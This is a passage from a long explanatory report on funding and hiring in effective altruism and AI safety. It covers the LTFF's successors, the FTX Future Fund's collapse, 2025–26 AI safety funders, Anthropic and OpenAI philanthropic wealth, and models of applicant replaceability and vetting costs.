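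The legal difficulty of paying individuals was another reason. A charity has to show that its money serves a charitable purpose, which is harder when the recipient is a person, a company or a group close to political advocacy than when it is another charity. CEA, which housed the fund, could handle most grants comfortably. But many of the grants that most excited Parikh created legal or reputational risk, and Parikh had started to choose which grants to consider based on what CEA could manage. Parikh called this tradeoff reasonable for CEA but did not personally want to make it.

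The fund therefore had the most trouble paying people without an employer, who also most needed a fund of this kind. The problem persists because the LTFF's successor at EA Funds also belongs to CEA. EA Funds and CEA say they are working on better procedures.

### Two successors

That successor, the Transformative AI Fund, has a full-time head, Lowe Lundin, and was hiring a second grantmaker when it opened. Like the LTFF, it funds individuals. It plans to publish quarterly reports on its decisions and response times. It started with about $1 million from the LTFF, which would pay for about 26 grants at the LTFF's 2023–24 average of about $38,000. The LTFF had made 141 grants in eleven months. The new fund is trying to raise much more, but until it does, it can replace only a small part of the LTFF's funding.

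Most of the LTFF's remaining money was to go through the other successor, a platform shared by several funders, which Habryka (2026) describes in *Lightcone Commons*. Habryka selects some evaluators, and funders can bring their own. Each evaluator ranks projects and states how much they would give each one before funding the next. Funders can rank projects the same way, or they can rank evaluators and have their money allocated according to the evaluators' lists. When two funders want the same project, they split the cost in proportion to the total each is giving away.

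Suppose one funder has $2 million and another has $1 million. The first would give a project up to $100,000, and the second up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 two to one, so the first pays about $66,700 and the second $33,300. The second then pays the remaining $50,000 alone. The first funder has spent $33,300 less than it was willing to, and the software moves that money to the next project on its list.

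This could suit an unusual applicant better than the LTFF's averages did. Nobody on the platform can veto a grant, and an unimpressed evaluator doesn't lower anyone else's score, so one enthusiastic evaluator with enough money can get an application funded. But evaluators don't have to read every application. Staff read each one when it arrives and rate it from one to five stars, and an unknown applicant with a low rating may never get a closer look.

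Evaluators receive 2% of the money that funders direct through them. This fee pays for work that people often did as a sideline, but it gives evaluators little reason to spend time on individuals, because they earn $800 for a $40,000 stipend and $20,000 for a $1 million grant to an organisation.

The platform accepts individuals and can arrange for a charity to take responsibility for their grant if the work counts as charitable. Some of its funders can pay for work that isn't charitable. The platform takes applications from most countries, but Habryka warned that sending grants to Russia or India was close to impossible. A reader in India suggested paying for research under a commercial contract instead, because India's restrictions on foreign donations don't cover payment for services. Habryka agreed to look into it.

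Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million, with a deadline of 23 August 2026 and recommendations by about 23 October. The platform doesn't appear to have published the results. Another reader complained that with a round every three months, people could wait two to five months for an answer. Habryka replied that the average would be nearer two months, that monthly rounds might follow in 2027, and that some applicants would hear much sooner from "direct grantors". Direct grantors have a budget they can spend at once, without anyone else's agreement. If a grantor gives a project $10,000 and the next round also chooses it, the first $10,000 from the round goes back into the grantor's budget, so the grantor can take another risk.

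### Calls that favour institutions and contacts

Other sources of money are harder for an unknown individual to use. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, has a $12 million grant from Open Philanthropy to distribute to academics and independent researchers. But according to its *Grantmaking* page, it considers only people nominated by experts with a strong record, because it has limited capacity to evaluate anyone else. It plans to open public calls. All four grant recipients it lists work at universities.

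Government funds tend to give larger grants. *The Alignment Project*, from the UK AI Security Institute, describes an international fund, backed by governments, AI companies and philanthropies including Schmidt Sciences, that gave each project between £50,000 and £1 million in 2025. Even the smallest of these grants is more than most six-month stipends. The institute received over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, so at most 7.5% succeeded. The call invited researchers from any discipline and didn't explicitly exclude people without an employer, but applicants at a university have an institution to hold the money, employ assistants and sign the contract. The call has closed, and the institute thought a similar one unlikely in 2026, though it expected to run further academic programmes.

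One exception was an Open Philanthropy call that was open to anyone, including people working independently. Open Philanthropy warned that it might have to pause the call if staff couldn't keep up with the applications.

### Is the shortage one of grantmakers?

FAR.AI and Open Philanthropy both mention having too little time to evaluate applicants, and Astral Codex Ten turned down some good ideas because it couldn't study them in enough depth to feel comfortable funding them. Some grantmakers believe the shortage of evaluation time has become the main limit on AI safety funding. Julian Hazell of Coefficient Giving estimated that 30 to 60 people worldwide seriously evaluate AI safety grants.

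The best evidence comes from Hazell's organisation, Coefficient Giving. Its technical AI safety team tripled to three grant investigators, and the team's grants rose from $40 million in 2024 to over $140 million in 2025. Hazell reported that impact per dollar stayed about the same. If the team had already been funding everything worthwhile in 2024, the extra $100 million should have gone to noticeably worse projects. Tyler John, who used to work there, also remembers plausible proposals that the organisation rejected or left waiting because nobody had time to assess them properly.

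This is good evidence that more staff helped, but it comes from one team judging its own grants, and the results of those grants may take years to appear. The field also grew between the two years, so the number of good projects may have grown too.

More hiring of this kind may not help individuals much. Each investigator was responsible for about $47 million a year, which would be more than 1,200 grants of the LTFF's average size, or about five every working day. A team can move that much money only by making large grants, mostly to organisations. Some of those organisations will then hire people or run fellowships, so individuals may benefit later, but nobody has more time to read a stranger's application for six months' pay.

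Parikh disagreed that evaluators' hours were the largest obstacle to spending billions of dollars well, and thought the field more urgently needed people who notice and act on important ideas that others have underrated. A hundred more evaluators who shared the existing ones' views might fund more of the same projects and miss the same opportunities.

Parikh was talking about how to spend billions well, and agreed that small grants benefit greatly from dedicated staff. The LTFF's history is consistent with this. Bergal blamed the slow replies largely on part-time managers who couldn't keep up with the applications, and in 2025 the fund still complained of limited evaluator attention. More evaluators could have given LTFF applicants faster answers in 2023, but they wouldn't have raised the number of grants much, since the fund had already approved more than it could pay for.

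Others want funders to pay for results instead. Grantmakers have to decide in advance whom to trust, so the amount they can spend well depends on how many people they can assess, however many grantmakers there are. A prize pays whoever gets the result. The Ansari XPRIZE offered $10 million for a private crewed spacecraft, and 26 teams from seven countries spent over $100 million trying to win it. An advance market commitment, in which donors promise to buy a product that meets a set standard, helped bring pneumococcal vaccines to more than 150 million children. Supporters want similar prizes and purchase commitments for AI safety, along with smaller bounties for specific results, such as reproducing a paper's central claim.

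Such schemes would let applicants who have no contacts prove their ability without a reference. But they pay only after the work is done. The XPRIZE teams together spent ten times the value of the prize, and a researcher who needs six months' rent can't fund the work in advance. Prizes also require a result that judges can recognise, and much safety research consists of working out what such a result would be. A more useful idea for our software engineer, from the same camp, is to copy Y Combinator, a start-up programme that makes quick decisions on thousands of applications and offers every successful company the same terms. A six-month stipend with a fixed amount and a fixed decision date would at least save managers and applicants the time they spend negotiating each grant.

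## Where the money comes from and how it has changed

A few very rich donors largely determine how many grants a fund can make and how many researchers a nonprofit can employ. Most of these donors founded or invested early in technology and cryptocurrency companies, so the money available to EA has risen and fallen with the prices of a few assets. It grew enormously up to 2021, shrank in 2022, and by late 2026 was growing faster than ever.

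### Todd's funding overhang

In the summer of 2021, Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours again argued that EA was shorter of people than of money, and this time he tried to estimate how much it had of each. He put the money committed to EA causes at about $46 billion, up from about $10 billion in 2015. Around $39 billion of it belonged to the founders of FTX and to Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz and Tuna fund Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) through their foundation, Good Ventures.

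Todd started from Rethink Priorities' estimate of 6,500 active members in 2019, defined as people who would rate their own engagement with EA at 3 or more out of 5. He added 14% for growth in 2020, which gave 7,400. The money had grown by about 36% a year since 2015, while he thought membership had recently grown by 10–20% a year.

Todd called the gap a funding overhang, and illustrated it with numbers that he described as "semi-made-up":

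| | 2015 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Committed funds | $10 billion | $50 billion |
| Income from the funds at 2% a year | $200 million | $1,000 million |
| Community members | 2,500 | 7,500 |
| Cost of employing 30% of them at $100,000 each | $75 million | $225 million |
| Left over each year | $125 million | $775 million |

Todd also compared the value of the members with the value of the money. If a member's work is worth $50,000 to $500,000 a year and the average career has 20 years left, each member is worth $1 million to $10 million, and all 7,400 are worth $7.4 billion to $74 billion. His central guess was $20 billion, less than half of the $46 billion in committed funds. But the top of his range is well above that amount, so the members could also be worth more than the money.

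A bigger weakness of the table as a guide to jobs is that it compares the funds' whole income with salaries for EA members, although donors also meant to spend the money on malaria nets, university research and much else. And 30% of 7,500 is 2,250 people, but by Todd's own rough estimate 650 people worked at EA organisations in 2019, so there were no posts for the other 1,600 or so.

Todd estimated vacancies from 80,000 Hours' job board, which had listed about 40 junior and supporting jobs in its top problem areas in two months, or perhaps 240 a year. He guessed that about 1,000 early-career members were looking for such jobs. On those figures, there were about four people for every vacancy at the height of the overhang, not counting applicants from outside the movement. Todd thought there were too few leaders to create the jobs. He would typically have preferred to find one more capable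 grantmaker, research leader or founder than a donor giving $3 million a year, and often than one giving $10 million.

Todd put the estimates together largely from memory and didn't check them with the donors. He mostly didn't discount fortunes for the chance that their owners would change their minds, though he warned that FTX's value could easily fall by 80%.

### The Future Fund's nine months

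FTX's founders began to give on a large scale in February 2022, when they launched the Future Fund to improve humanity's long-term prospects. The fund planned to distribute between $100 million and $1 billion that year, according to The Block's *FTX Foundation's Future Fund team resigns, condemns exchange's behavior*. By mid-June, less than four months after the launch, it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, nearly a third of what Todd thought the whole movement gave away in a year.

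About $20 million went to 76 projects on AI. The fund gave more than 100 people, called regrantors, budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars each to spend on projects they knew about. They made 168 grants worth $31 million, most of them for less than $50,000. People who knew a regrantor could get money quickly, because the fund usually reviewed regrantors' proposals within 72 hours. But it didn't publish the regrantors' names, so a stranger couldn't ask one for a grant.

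People the fund didn't know could apply through an open call, which drew more than 1,700 applications in three weeks. The fund approved 69 of them, for $27 million, and judged that the call had gone somewhat worse than expected. Its staff chose the remaining 25 grants themselves, for about $73 million. Across all three routes, 41 grants of at least $500,000 made up more than four-fifths of the money, so even the most generous new funder in EA's history was spending mostly on organisations and large projects.

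FTX collapsed that November. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, who ran the Future Fund, resigned on 10 November. Reynolds (2022) reported the next day, in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*, that they could no longer process grants and expected to be unable to honour many they had already committed. Some grantees had left other jobs to do the funded work.

Open Philanthropy was the obvious place for them to turn, but it was short of money too. The share price of Meta, Facebook's parent company, had fallen sharply, and more projects were competing for what was left. Karnofsky announced in Open Philanthropy's *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* that it would pause most new grants for work on the long-term future, which included AI safety. It would honour existing commitments and still consider urgent requests, especially small ones that were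 clearly good enough. Its open calls would still accept applications, but most would not be assessed until the pause ended. Open Philanthropy also invited people who had lost FTX money to apply, in *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees*. It did not promise them special treatment, and it warned that the bar would probably rise.

Outsiders couldn't tell how much wealth the movement's main donors had lost. *Overall Open Philanthropy funding*, an EA Forum post, reports that Karnofsky thought public estimates of the couple's wealth were much too low, partly because they left out money already in foundations. Moskovitz replied that Bloomberg's estimate was close, apart from about $3 billion in foundation assets, and that Forbes's estimate was about half of Bloomberg's.

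Open Philanthropy ended the pause in January 2023 and resumed grantmaking with a higher bar for funding. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, it set the bar by ranking nearly all the grants it had made over 18 months and estimating how much it could spend each year if the money had to last 20 to 50 years.

Todd's figures would not have predicted any of this. They imply that FTX's founders accounted for about $18 billion of the $46 billion. Subtracting that and halving the rest leaves $14 billion, and 2% of that is $280 million a year, still more than the $225 million needed to employ 30% of the members. By this calculation there was an overhang throughout the crisis, even though one large funder was gone and the other had stopped assessing most applications. The people both had attracted were still there, and many turned to the LTFF, which had to raise its own bar.

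Funding returned unevenly. Open Philanthropy later said that it had spent too slowly on technical safety research in 2024, partly because it had trouble hiring qualified senior staff. The staff shortage therefore slowed spending by the donor that could most easily have funded the researchers the LTFF couldn't afford.

### AI safety funders in 2025 and 2026

The most useful overview of recent giving is a digest that one person compiled for the EA Forum in August 2026. It covers only grants for AI safety:

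| Funder | What it is | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Foundation funded mainly by Moskovitz and Tuna | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to wealthy donors, with some funds of its own | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit that owns part of OpenAI | $0 | $250 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | Swiss nonprofit concerned with AI misuse, AI welfare and cooperation between AI systems | $30 million | $100 million |
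| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Distributes the money of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype | $35 million | $30 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | Science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, mostly for academics | $10 million | $20 million |
| Lightcone Commons | Platform shared by several donors | $0 | $20 million |
| Manifund | Open platform on which grants and applications are public | $6 million | $6 million |

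The rows add up to about $540 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. Both totals count some money twice. Moskovitz and Tallinn, for instance, both contribute to Lightcone Commons. The 2026 column also relies on bold extrapolation. The Longview figure is double what the compiler thought Longview had moved in the first half of the year. The OpenAI Foundation has said it will give away $1 billion across all its causes in 2026, and the compiler guessed that a quarter of this would go to AI safety.

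The estimate for Coefficient Giving is the most important one, and the organisation's own figures support it. According to *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and the training of newcomers in 2024, then $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. The compiler reached a higher figure for 2025 by adding up public grants from two of the organisation's funds, which probably cover a slightly different range of work.

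Grantees may spend a $1 billion commitment over several years. Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they can't be trusted, will get more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, will get $68 million over three. Coefficient Giving also approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. These three grants make up almost 30% of the $1 billion. Some of the money will pay for computing power, and some for higher salaries for people who already have jobs.

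Even so, the change since 2023 is very large. A billion dollars is about $900,000 for each of the field's full-time workers in 2025, who numbered about 1,100 according to the EA Forum's growth analysis. A general lack of money for salaries is unlikely to still explain why AI safety organisations turn away good applicants. Coefficient Giving's staff say that staff time is the main limit on their own work, and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. They also expect to keep rejecting many proposals, "even good ones", to concentrate on their most important bets.

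Very little of the new money comes in amounts suited to one person. For 2025, the digest lists 226 public grants from Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field, averaging nearly $1.8 million. Manifund made 234 grants averaging about $26,000, for a total of $6 million, or 1.5% as much money. BlueDot Impact planned to increase its quick grants to people and new projects tenfold in 2026, but that would still come to only about $4 million. The reported tripling of AI safety funding therefore doesn't show that six-month stipends have tripled too. Coefficient Giving does pay individuals through its career programme, but its totals don't show how much.

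### Dependence on one couple

Coefficient Giving has been trying to find other donors. In 2025 it directed more than $1 billion across all its causes, including over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures (Berger, 2026, *2025 Letter from the CEO*). This outside money had more than doubled since the previous year, but Moskovitz and Tuna still supplied roughly four-fifths of the total.

In January 2025 Todd estimated that more than half of philanthropic money for AI safety came from Good Ventures, and that many organisations got around 80% of their budgets from it. Such an organisation effectively needs Good Ventures' approval to hire another researcher. If Good Ventures refuses, the organisation has few other funders to ask, and if Good Ventures cuts back, as it did in 2022, many employers stop hiring at the same time.

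The couple's preferences also affect which research people can get paid for. Todd listed several kinds of work that Good Ventures had recently stopped supporting:

- many think tanks that lean Republican;
- research on whether digital minds could be conscious or deserve moral concern;
- organisations linked to the rationalist community, an online movement concerned with clear thinking, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute;
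- many think tanks outside the United States, which were themselves wary of seeming to be under an American funder's influence.

Each decision may have been reasonable. But a researcher on digital minds who lost this support couldn't regain it by doing better research.

American law also bars private foundations such as Good Ventures from paying for political campaigns, and severely restricts their support for lobbying and for 501(c)(4) organisations. These nonprofits can lobby much more freely than ordinary charities but can't offer donors a tax deduction. Someone who wants to persuade legislators to regulate AI therefore has to raise money from individuals, who can give to such groups without these restrictions.

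Coefficient Giving has estimated that the projects it recommends to outside donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal grants in AI safety, because they include some that Good Ventures is badly placed to fund. The estimate may be too high, since Coefficient Giving wants those donors' money. But if it's roughly right, some people without funding in 2025 had a stronger case for it than some who received it.

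### Anthropic's shares

Many people in AI safety expect the next large donors to come from Anthropic, whose founders and early staff include people with ties to EA. The company sold shares to the public at $83 each on 18 November 2026, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion, and trading began the next day. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) distinguishes three pools of charitable money, each with its own conditions.

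The founders' money is the largest source of funding and the least certain. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their shares in the company, worth $112 billion at the offer price. The prospectus calls these pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders haven't decided how much to give, when, or to whom. They may have to keep their shares for up to a year, though they can probably sell some after about six months.

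Anthropic has also put 5% of its shares into a new Public Benefit Fund. These were worth about $74 billion on 23 November, when the share price was $87.64. The board may add up to another 2% each time the price rises by half, starting from the offer price, so the next addition could come at about $124.50. Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026), which examines the prospectus, explains that the price must first have closed above the target on at least 90 of the previous 120 trading days, and that the board can still decide against adding shares. Anthropic owns the fund outright and hasn't yet given any of the shares to anyone outside the company. Until the board adopts a way of governing the fund, the board itself decides who gets the money.

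The employees' money will probably arrive first. About half of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees have pledged shares to charity, and the company adds three shares for each one that longer-serving employees pledge and one for each that newer employees pledge. At a share price of $95, the news site TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion and that matching would add about $53 billion. Some of these gifts predate the stock market debut, since Anthropic recorded $541 million in matching expenses for 2025. But most employees can't sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027. The restriction lasts up to 180 days, until mid-May, but could end slightly earlier, after the company reports its first-quarter results.

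Even then, the money may not reach a working charity for years. Many donors use donor-advised funds, accounts that hold money already given to charity until the donor recommends where it should go. The donor gets the tax deduction immediately, and the law sets no deadline for paying the money out.

### OpenAI's foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI's nonprofit parent and possibly the world's richest foundation, owns about 26% of the company, so its funding doesn't depend on anyone's pledge. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) values this stake at about $130 billion, which implies that OpenAI is worth $500 billion. At the $850 billion valuation reported earlier in 2026, the stake would be worth about $220 billion, or $90 billion more.

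The foundation's causes include life sciences, AI's economic effects and what it calls AI resilience. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, runs the resilience programme, which covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. The foundation plans to grant $1 billion in 2026, which is less than 1% of its wealth on either valuation. The digest's compiler could find only two people working on its AI safety grants.

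### How much could reach AI safety research?

Reports of a charitable windfall often add together money at different stages. A pledge is a statement that someone intends to give. A donation can't go back to the donor, but it may still be sitting in an account. A grant has a named recipient, who can use it to hire somebody.

| Money | Approximate size | Stage in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic founders' pledges | $112 billion | Pledged, revocable, shares locked for up to a year |
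| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | Set aside by the company, no timetable for grants |
| Anthropic employees' shares and the company's match | $76 billion | Mostly pledged, most shares locked until spring 2027 |
| OpenAI Foundation's stake | $130–220 billion | Owned by a nonprofit, with $1 billion of grants planned for 2026 |
| Coefficient Giving's AI safety work | over $1 billion | On track to be committed to recipients in 2026 |

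The Anthropic figures change daily. TechCrunch gave a total of $156 billion for the fund, the employees' shares and the match, based on a price of $95 a share. Canelakes calculated that the total was $12 billion lower four days later.

Nobody has published a credible estimate of how much of this will pay for AI safety research. Nan Ransohoff, who heads work on public goods at the payments company Stripe, estimated in May 2026 that the leading AI companies could create about $370 billion in philanthropic assets. Giving away a tenth of that each year would amount to $37 billion annually. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, discussed this model in an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. He said "we have basically no idea" what will happen, because Anthropic's donors are a collection of individuals.

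By Ransohoff's numbers, each 1% that went to AI safety would be $370 million a year, slightly more than Coefficient Giving committed to the field in 2025. A small share would therefore be enough to transform the field, but AI safety may receive very little. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says that the company does its safety research in-house because the work also has commercial value, and that the new fund will let it do other things, such as making large donations to traditional nonprofits or giving money directly to particular groups of people. Its main example is helping workers whose jobs AI disrupts. The fund may therefore pay for little or no outside safety research. Employees may prefer to fund work on malaria or farm animals, and at least one founder plans to contribute to a US government savings scheme for children, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record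 IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026).

Money that donors have promised but not yet given has already changed the field. Coefficient Giving says that one reason it is growing so fast in 2026 is to build organisations that can use later donations well, since they need time to hire and plan. Some of the hiring that people expect Anthropic's wealth to fund is therefore already under way, paid for by Moskovitz and Tuna.

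### Would the new donors favour some kinds of safety work?

Critics on the EA Forum worry about what these donors will want to fund. One argued that money from Anthropic's staff would pay for large numbers of technical researchers who accept the company's basic assumptions that safety is a solvable technical problem and that building more capable systems helps to solve it. In this critic's view, people who want to halt the development of superhuman AI would get nothing, and the researchers' presence would reassure the public that the industry had the risks under control.

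The writer this was addressed to had welcomed the new money, and she largely agreed about where it would go. She thought technical research was worth paying for even if nobody could be sure it would succeed, and proposed that other donors give to lobbying and advocacy groups instead. That could work if there are enough such donors. Good Ventures can't fund much of this work, for the legal reasons above, and many Anthropic employees have promised their shares to ordinary charities, which can do only limited lobbying.

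Anthropic's behaviour is mixed evidence on whether funders tied to the company would support AI regulation. In 2026 it gave $40 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for safeguards on AI, so a tie to the company needn't rule out such support. But it has also said that none of the Public Benefit Fund's shares will pay for lobbying or political giving. And funding a campaign for safeguards that the company supports is very different from funding one to shut it down.

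The financial conflict is clearest when a charity's wealth consists of shares in an AI company. If the OpenAI Foundation paid for a campaign that slowed OpenAI down, its own endowment would shrink. An employee who has sold their shares and put the proceeds in a donor-advised fund doesn't have this conflict, but may still have friends at the company and share its outlook. Coefficient Giving is somewhere in between. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and a spokesperson has said that he and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they wouldn't profit from it personally. Berger rejects the idea that his organisation is "the Anthropic Foundation" and says it doesn't have the same personal stake in the rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic.

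If the critics are right about what the donors prefer to fund, most of the new jobs would be in technical research, which already has plenty of strong junior applicants. Political advocacy would remain short of money even in a year when AI safety as a whole had more than it could spend.

### Global health and animal welfare

Extra money is easier to use in global health. GiveWell compares programmes with a benchmark originally based on giving cash to poor households, and in November 2025 it was funding those it thought were at least eight times as cost-effective as that benchmark. With more money, it can lower the threshold and fund programmes it had left out, such as malaria prevention in another region. Existing charities and health ministries can often run these programmes. Cuts in government aid have also left gaps that private donors can fill.

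In 2024 GiveWell raised $415 million and directed $397 million. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving alone raised its allocation to GiveWell's recommendations for the year to $1 billion. If GiveWell could spend all of it with its 60 researchers, each would be responsible for almost $17 million, about twice as much as GiveWell had planned for the year. This money could protect many children from malaria while creating few research jobs, which helps explain why GiveWell makes offers to fewer than one in a thousand applicants for its senior research posts despite having so much to give away.

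Donors could also fund more research. A reader commenting on *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* suggested funding more research on family planning and economic growth, and supporting other charity evaluators, such as the Happier Lives Institute, which judges programmes by their effect on people's wellbeing. This funding would employ people who disagree with some of GiveWell's methods and whom GiveWell might never hire.

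Animal welfare has much less money, and Todd was unsure in 2021 whether it had a funding overhang. In 2015 its charities lacked the money to hire volunteers who already wanted to work for them, so extra donations could fund jobs fairly directly. Coefficient Giving says it is significantly increasing its grants for farm animals in 2026, and some animal charities hope for a share of Anthropic's wealth. But their growth also depends heavily on a few donors, and a charity that hires ten campaigners on a two-year grant will need someone to renew the grant to keep them.

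## Why vacancies and rejected applicants exist together

According to *How to have an impact when the job market is not cooperating*, a set of 80,000 Hours slides for jobseekers, people often struggle to land jobs at the same time as organisations sometimes struggle to hire. In the simplest economic model, this can't last, because employers with too many applicants fill their posts and perhaps lower the pay, while employers with too few raise pay until somebody suitable applies.

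People in EA have suggested five reasons why jobs stay vacant while many applicants are rejected: applicants differ greatly in ability, good ones are hard to identify, few people have time to supervise them, the pay attracts the wrong people, and employers recruit mainly from people they already know.

### How much better is the best applicant?

A candidate is replaceable to the extent that whoever would be hired instead would do the job as well. Many jobseekers reason that if 300 people apply, someone nearly as good will take the job, so their application hardly matters. Employers, however, often feel that losing their first choice would be a serious setback. 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019) tested both views by simulating random applicants in a spreadsheet and comparing the best with the second-best. Either view can be right, depending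 on how ability is distributed.

The mathematics comes from *The Impact of Competition on Prices with Numerous Firms* (Gabaix, Laibson and colleagues, 2016), which examines how much a firm can charge when it has many competitors. The answer depends on the expected gap between the highest and second-highest of *n* random draws. This gap is also what an employer loses, on average, when its first choice says no.

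Suppose the average applicant would produce one unit of work a year. If ability is spread evenly between 0 and 2, the expected gap between the best and second-best of *n* applicants is 2/(*n* + 1). If ability is exponential, with many weak applicants and steadily fewer strong ones, the expected gap is exactly 1 for any *n*. If it follows a Pareto distribution, which has a much longer tail of exceptional people, the expected gap grows with *n* and is about 0.44 × √*n* for a tail exponent of 2.

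| Distribution of ability | Gap with 10 applicants | Gap with 100 | Gap with 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| Exponential | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pareto, exponent 2 | 1.4 | 4.4 | 14 |

A uniform distribution has a ceiling, and as more people apply, the top applicants crowd together just below it. An exponential distribution has no ceiling, and the winner's average lead over the runner-up is the same however good the runner-up is. In the Pareto case, the average lead is larger when the runner-up is better, and the runner-up's expected output is half of the winner's, whether 10 people apply or 1,000.

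Human abilities probably don't follow any of these curves exactly. On a normal distribution (a bell curve), the best of 10 applicants leads the second best by about 0.54 standard deviations on average, and the best of 100 leads by about 0.36. 80,000 Hours thought the gap levelled out at around 0.3. Gabaix and colleagues show that it keeps shrinking, but so slowly that with a million applicants it is still about a third as large as with ten.

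For research jobs, 80,000 Hours suspected that something like a lognormal distribution was more realistic, in which the logarithm of ability follows a bell curve. It found that as a hiring round grows, the gap between the best applicant and the runner-up stays constant if the curve's spread is 0.4 and widens if the spread is larger. Someone better than 84% of applicants produces about 1.5 times as much as the median applicant with a spread of 0.4, and 2.7 times as much with a spread of 1. So two reasonable people with slightly different impressions of their colleagues could disagree about whether a larger hiring round makes the best applicant easier or harder to replace.

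There isn't much evidence on how widely output varies between people in the same job. 80,000 Hours had seen some evidence that it is normally distributed even in complex jobs such as medicine. But in sales, people in the top quartile outsell someone at the 25th percentile by more than 1,000%, according to research cited by UCLA Anderson Review, though a salesperson's territory and luck presumably matter too. Applicants for one job may also differ less than the whole population does, because very weak candidates often don't apply and the most able want something more senior.

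An employer with ten vacancies can find its top candidate irreplaceable and still have trouble choosing the last person to hire. If ability is exponentially distributed, the gap between the tenth and eleventh applicants is a tenth of the gap between the first and second. In the lognormal spreadsheet, it was a twentieth. One organisation, which was hiring ten people, told 80,000 Hours that its best candidates were all about equally good. This is consistent with other employers dreading the loss of their favourite. The LTFF described the same small gaps when it called the applications around its bar "pretty similar".

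All of this assumes that employers can see ability, but they see only scores. Suppose that ability and scores both follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.5, which would be good for a hiring test. Among 100 applicants, the top scorer leads the runner-up by an average of 0.36 standard deviations in score but only 0.18 in ability. The top scorer is the better of the two about 56% of the time, only slightly more often than chance. 80,000 Hours also found that adding random errors to its own model shrank the gaps.

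Unequal ability can explain why an employer would rather leave a post empty than lower its standard. It explains less well why employers turn away people they would have loved to hire, as Rethink Priorities did. Leaders in the 2024 survey put the average difference between their first and second choices for a junior post at about $89,000. But they rarely see the runner-up at work, and if their tests are as noisy as in the example, much of that difference may not be real.

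### The cost of finding out who is suitable

In *EA is vetting-constrained*, Alfrink (2019) noted that EA had billions of dollars and many capable people who couldn't find EA jobs. Alfrink estimated that at least 10 to 20 young organisations wanted some of that money to hire these people, and knew at least five of the founders personally. Alfrink thought the organisations lacked funding partly because funders were holding out for very high standards, and partly because funders had too few staff to check whether new organisations met them.

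The evidence was a few anecdotes. One funder rejected a start-up after an interview, explaining that it relied more on references because it lacked the expertise to evaluate such projects. Another start-up approached at least four funders. Three deferred to a fourth, which promised an answer in November, then December, then after the holidays, and still hadn't given one when Alfrink wrote.

The same difficulty arises in hiring, even when the test is good. Suppose 500 people apply and 50 are suitable. A test passes 80% of the suitable people and only 10% of the others. A second test is just as accurate and makes its mistakes independently of the first.

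| Stage | Suitable | Unsuitable | Share suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 50 | 450 | 10% |
| Passed the first test | 40 | 45 | 47% |
| Passed both tests | 32 | 4.5 | 88% |

After one test, the employer has 85 candidates, and fewer than half of them are suitable. The second test removes most of the unsuitable ones, but the two tests together also eliminate 18 of the 50 suitable applicants. If each second test takes five hours to mark, marking 85 of them takes 425 hours, or more than ten weeks of full-time work. An employer with one vacancy will then reject 31 of the 32 suitable applicants who passed both tests.

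If another 500 people apply, all unsuitable, 135 candidates will pass the first test and only 30% of them will be suitable. The supply of good researchers hasn't changed, but finding one now takes more work. The extra applicants may not be new to the field. Joel on Software (2005), a programmer's blog, pointed out that a company that hires the best of 200 applicants hasn't hired from the top 0.5% of programmers, because the other 199 apply elsewhere. In an extreme case, the same 199 people apply for every job, along with one newcomer who gets it. Every employer then rejects 99.5% of its applicants, although almost every programmer has a job.

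Employers also repeat each other's assessments of applicants. Someone who reaches the last stage at one organisation usually starts from the beginning at the next, because the first doesn't share what it learned. UCLA Anderson Review imagines an alternative in which a person rejected by Google brings a smaller company a file of everything Google found out. In the discussion of Alfrink's post, an organiser of a group of small EA donors described trying to arrange something similar for grants. The organiser had spent about five months trying to discuss shared applications with an established grant programme, which still had no opinion on whether sharing was a good idea. One argument against sharing is that another funder might support projects that the first had rejected for good reason. This objection is stronger the more accurate the first funder's judgement is.

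If vetting is the main obstacle, adding evaluators should uncover more good people or projects without lowering the standard. Coefficient Giving's report on its enlarged technical team is consistent with this. Open Philanthropy's 2018 round is too, because staff had to work with someone for about two months before they could judge that person.

Several grantmakers who replied to Alfrink disagreed. A manager of the EA Meta Fund, which supported community projects, said that its first open round had brought fewer applications than expected and that the fund had had time to vet more. The fund approved about a quarter of the applications, and the manager was fairly confident that half fell short. The remaining quarter seemed borderline, and further investigation mostly confirmed the first impression. A year later the fund was still getting only about 12 applications per round.

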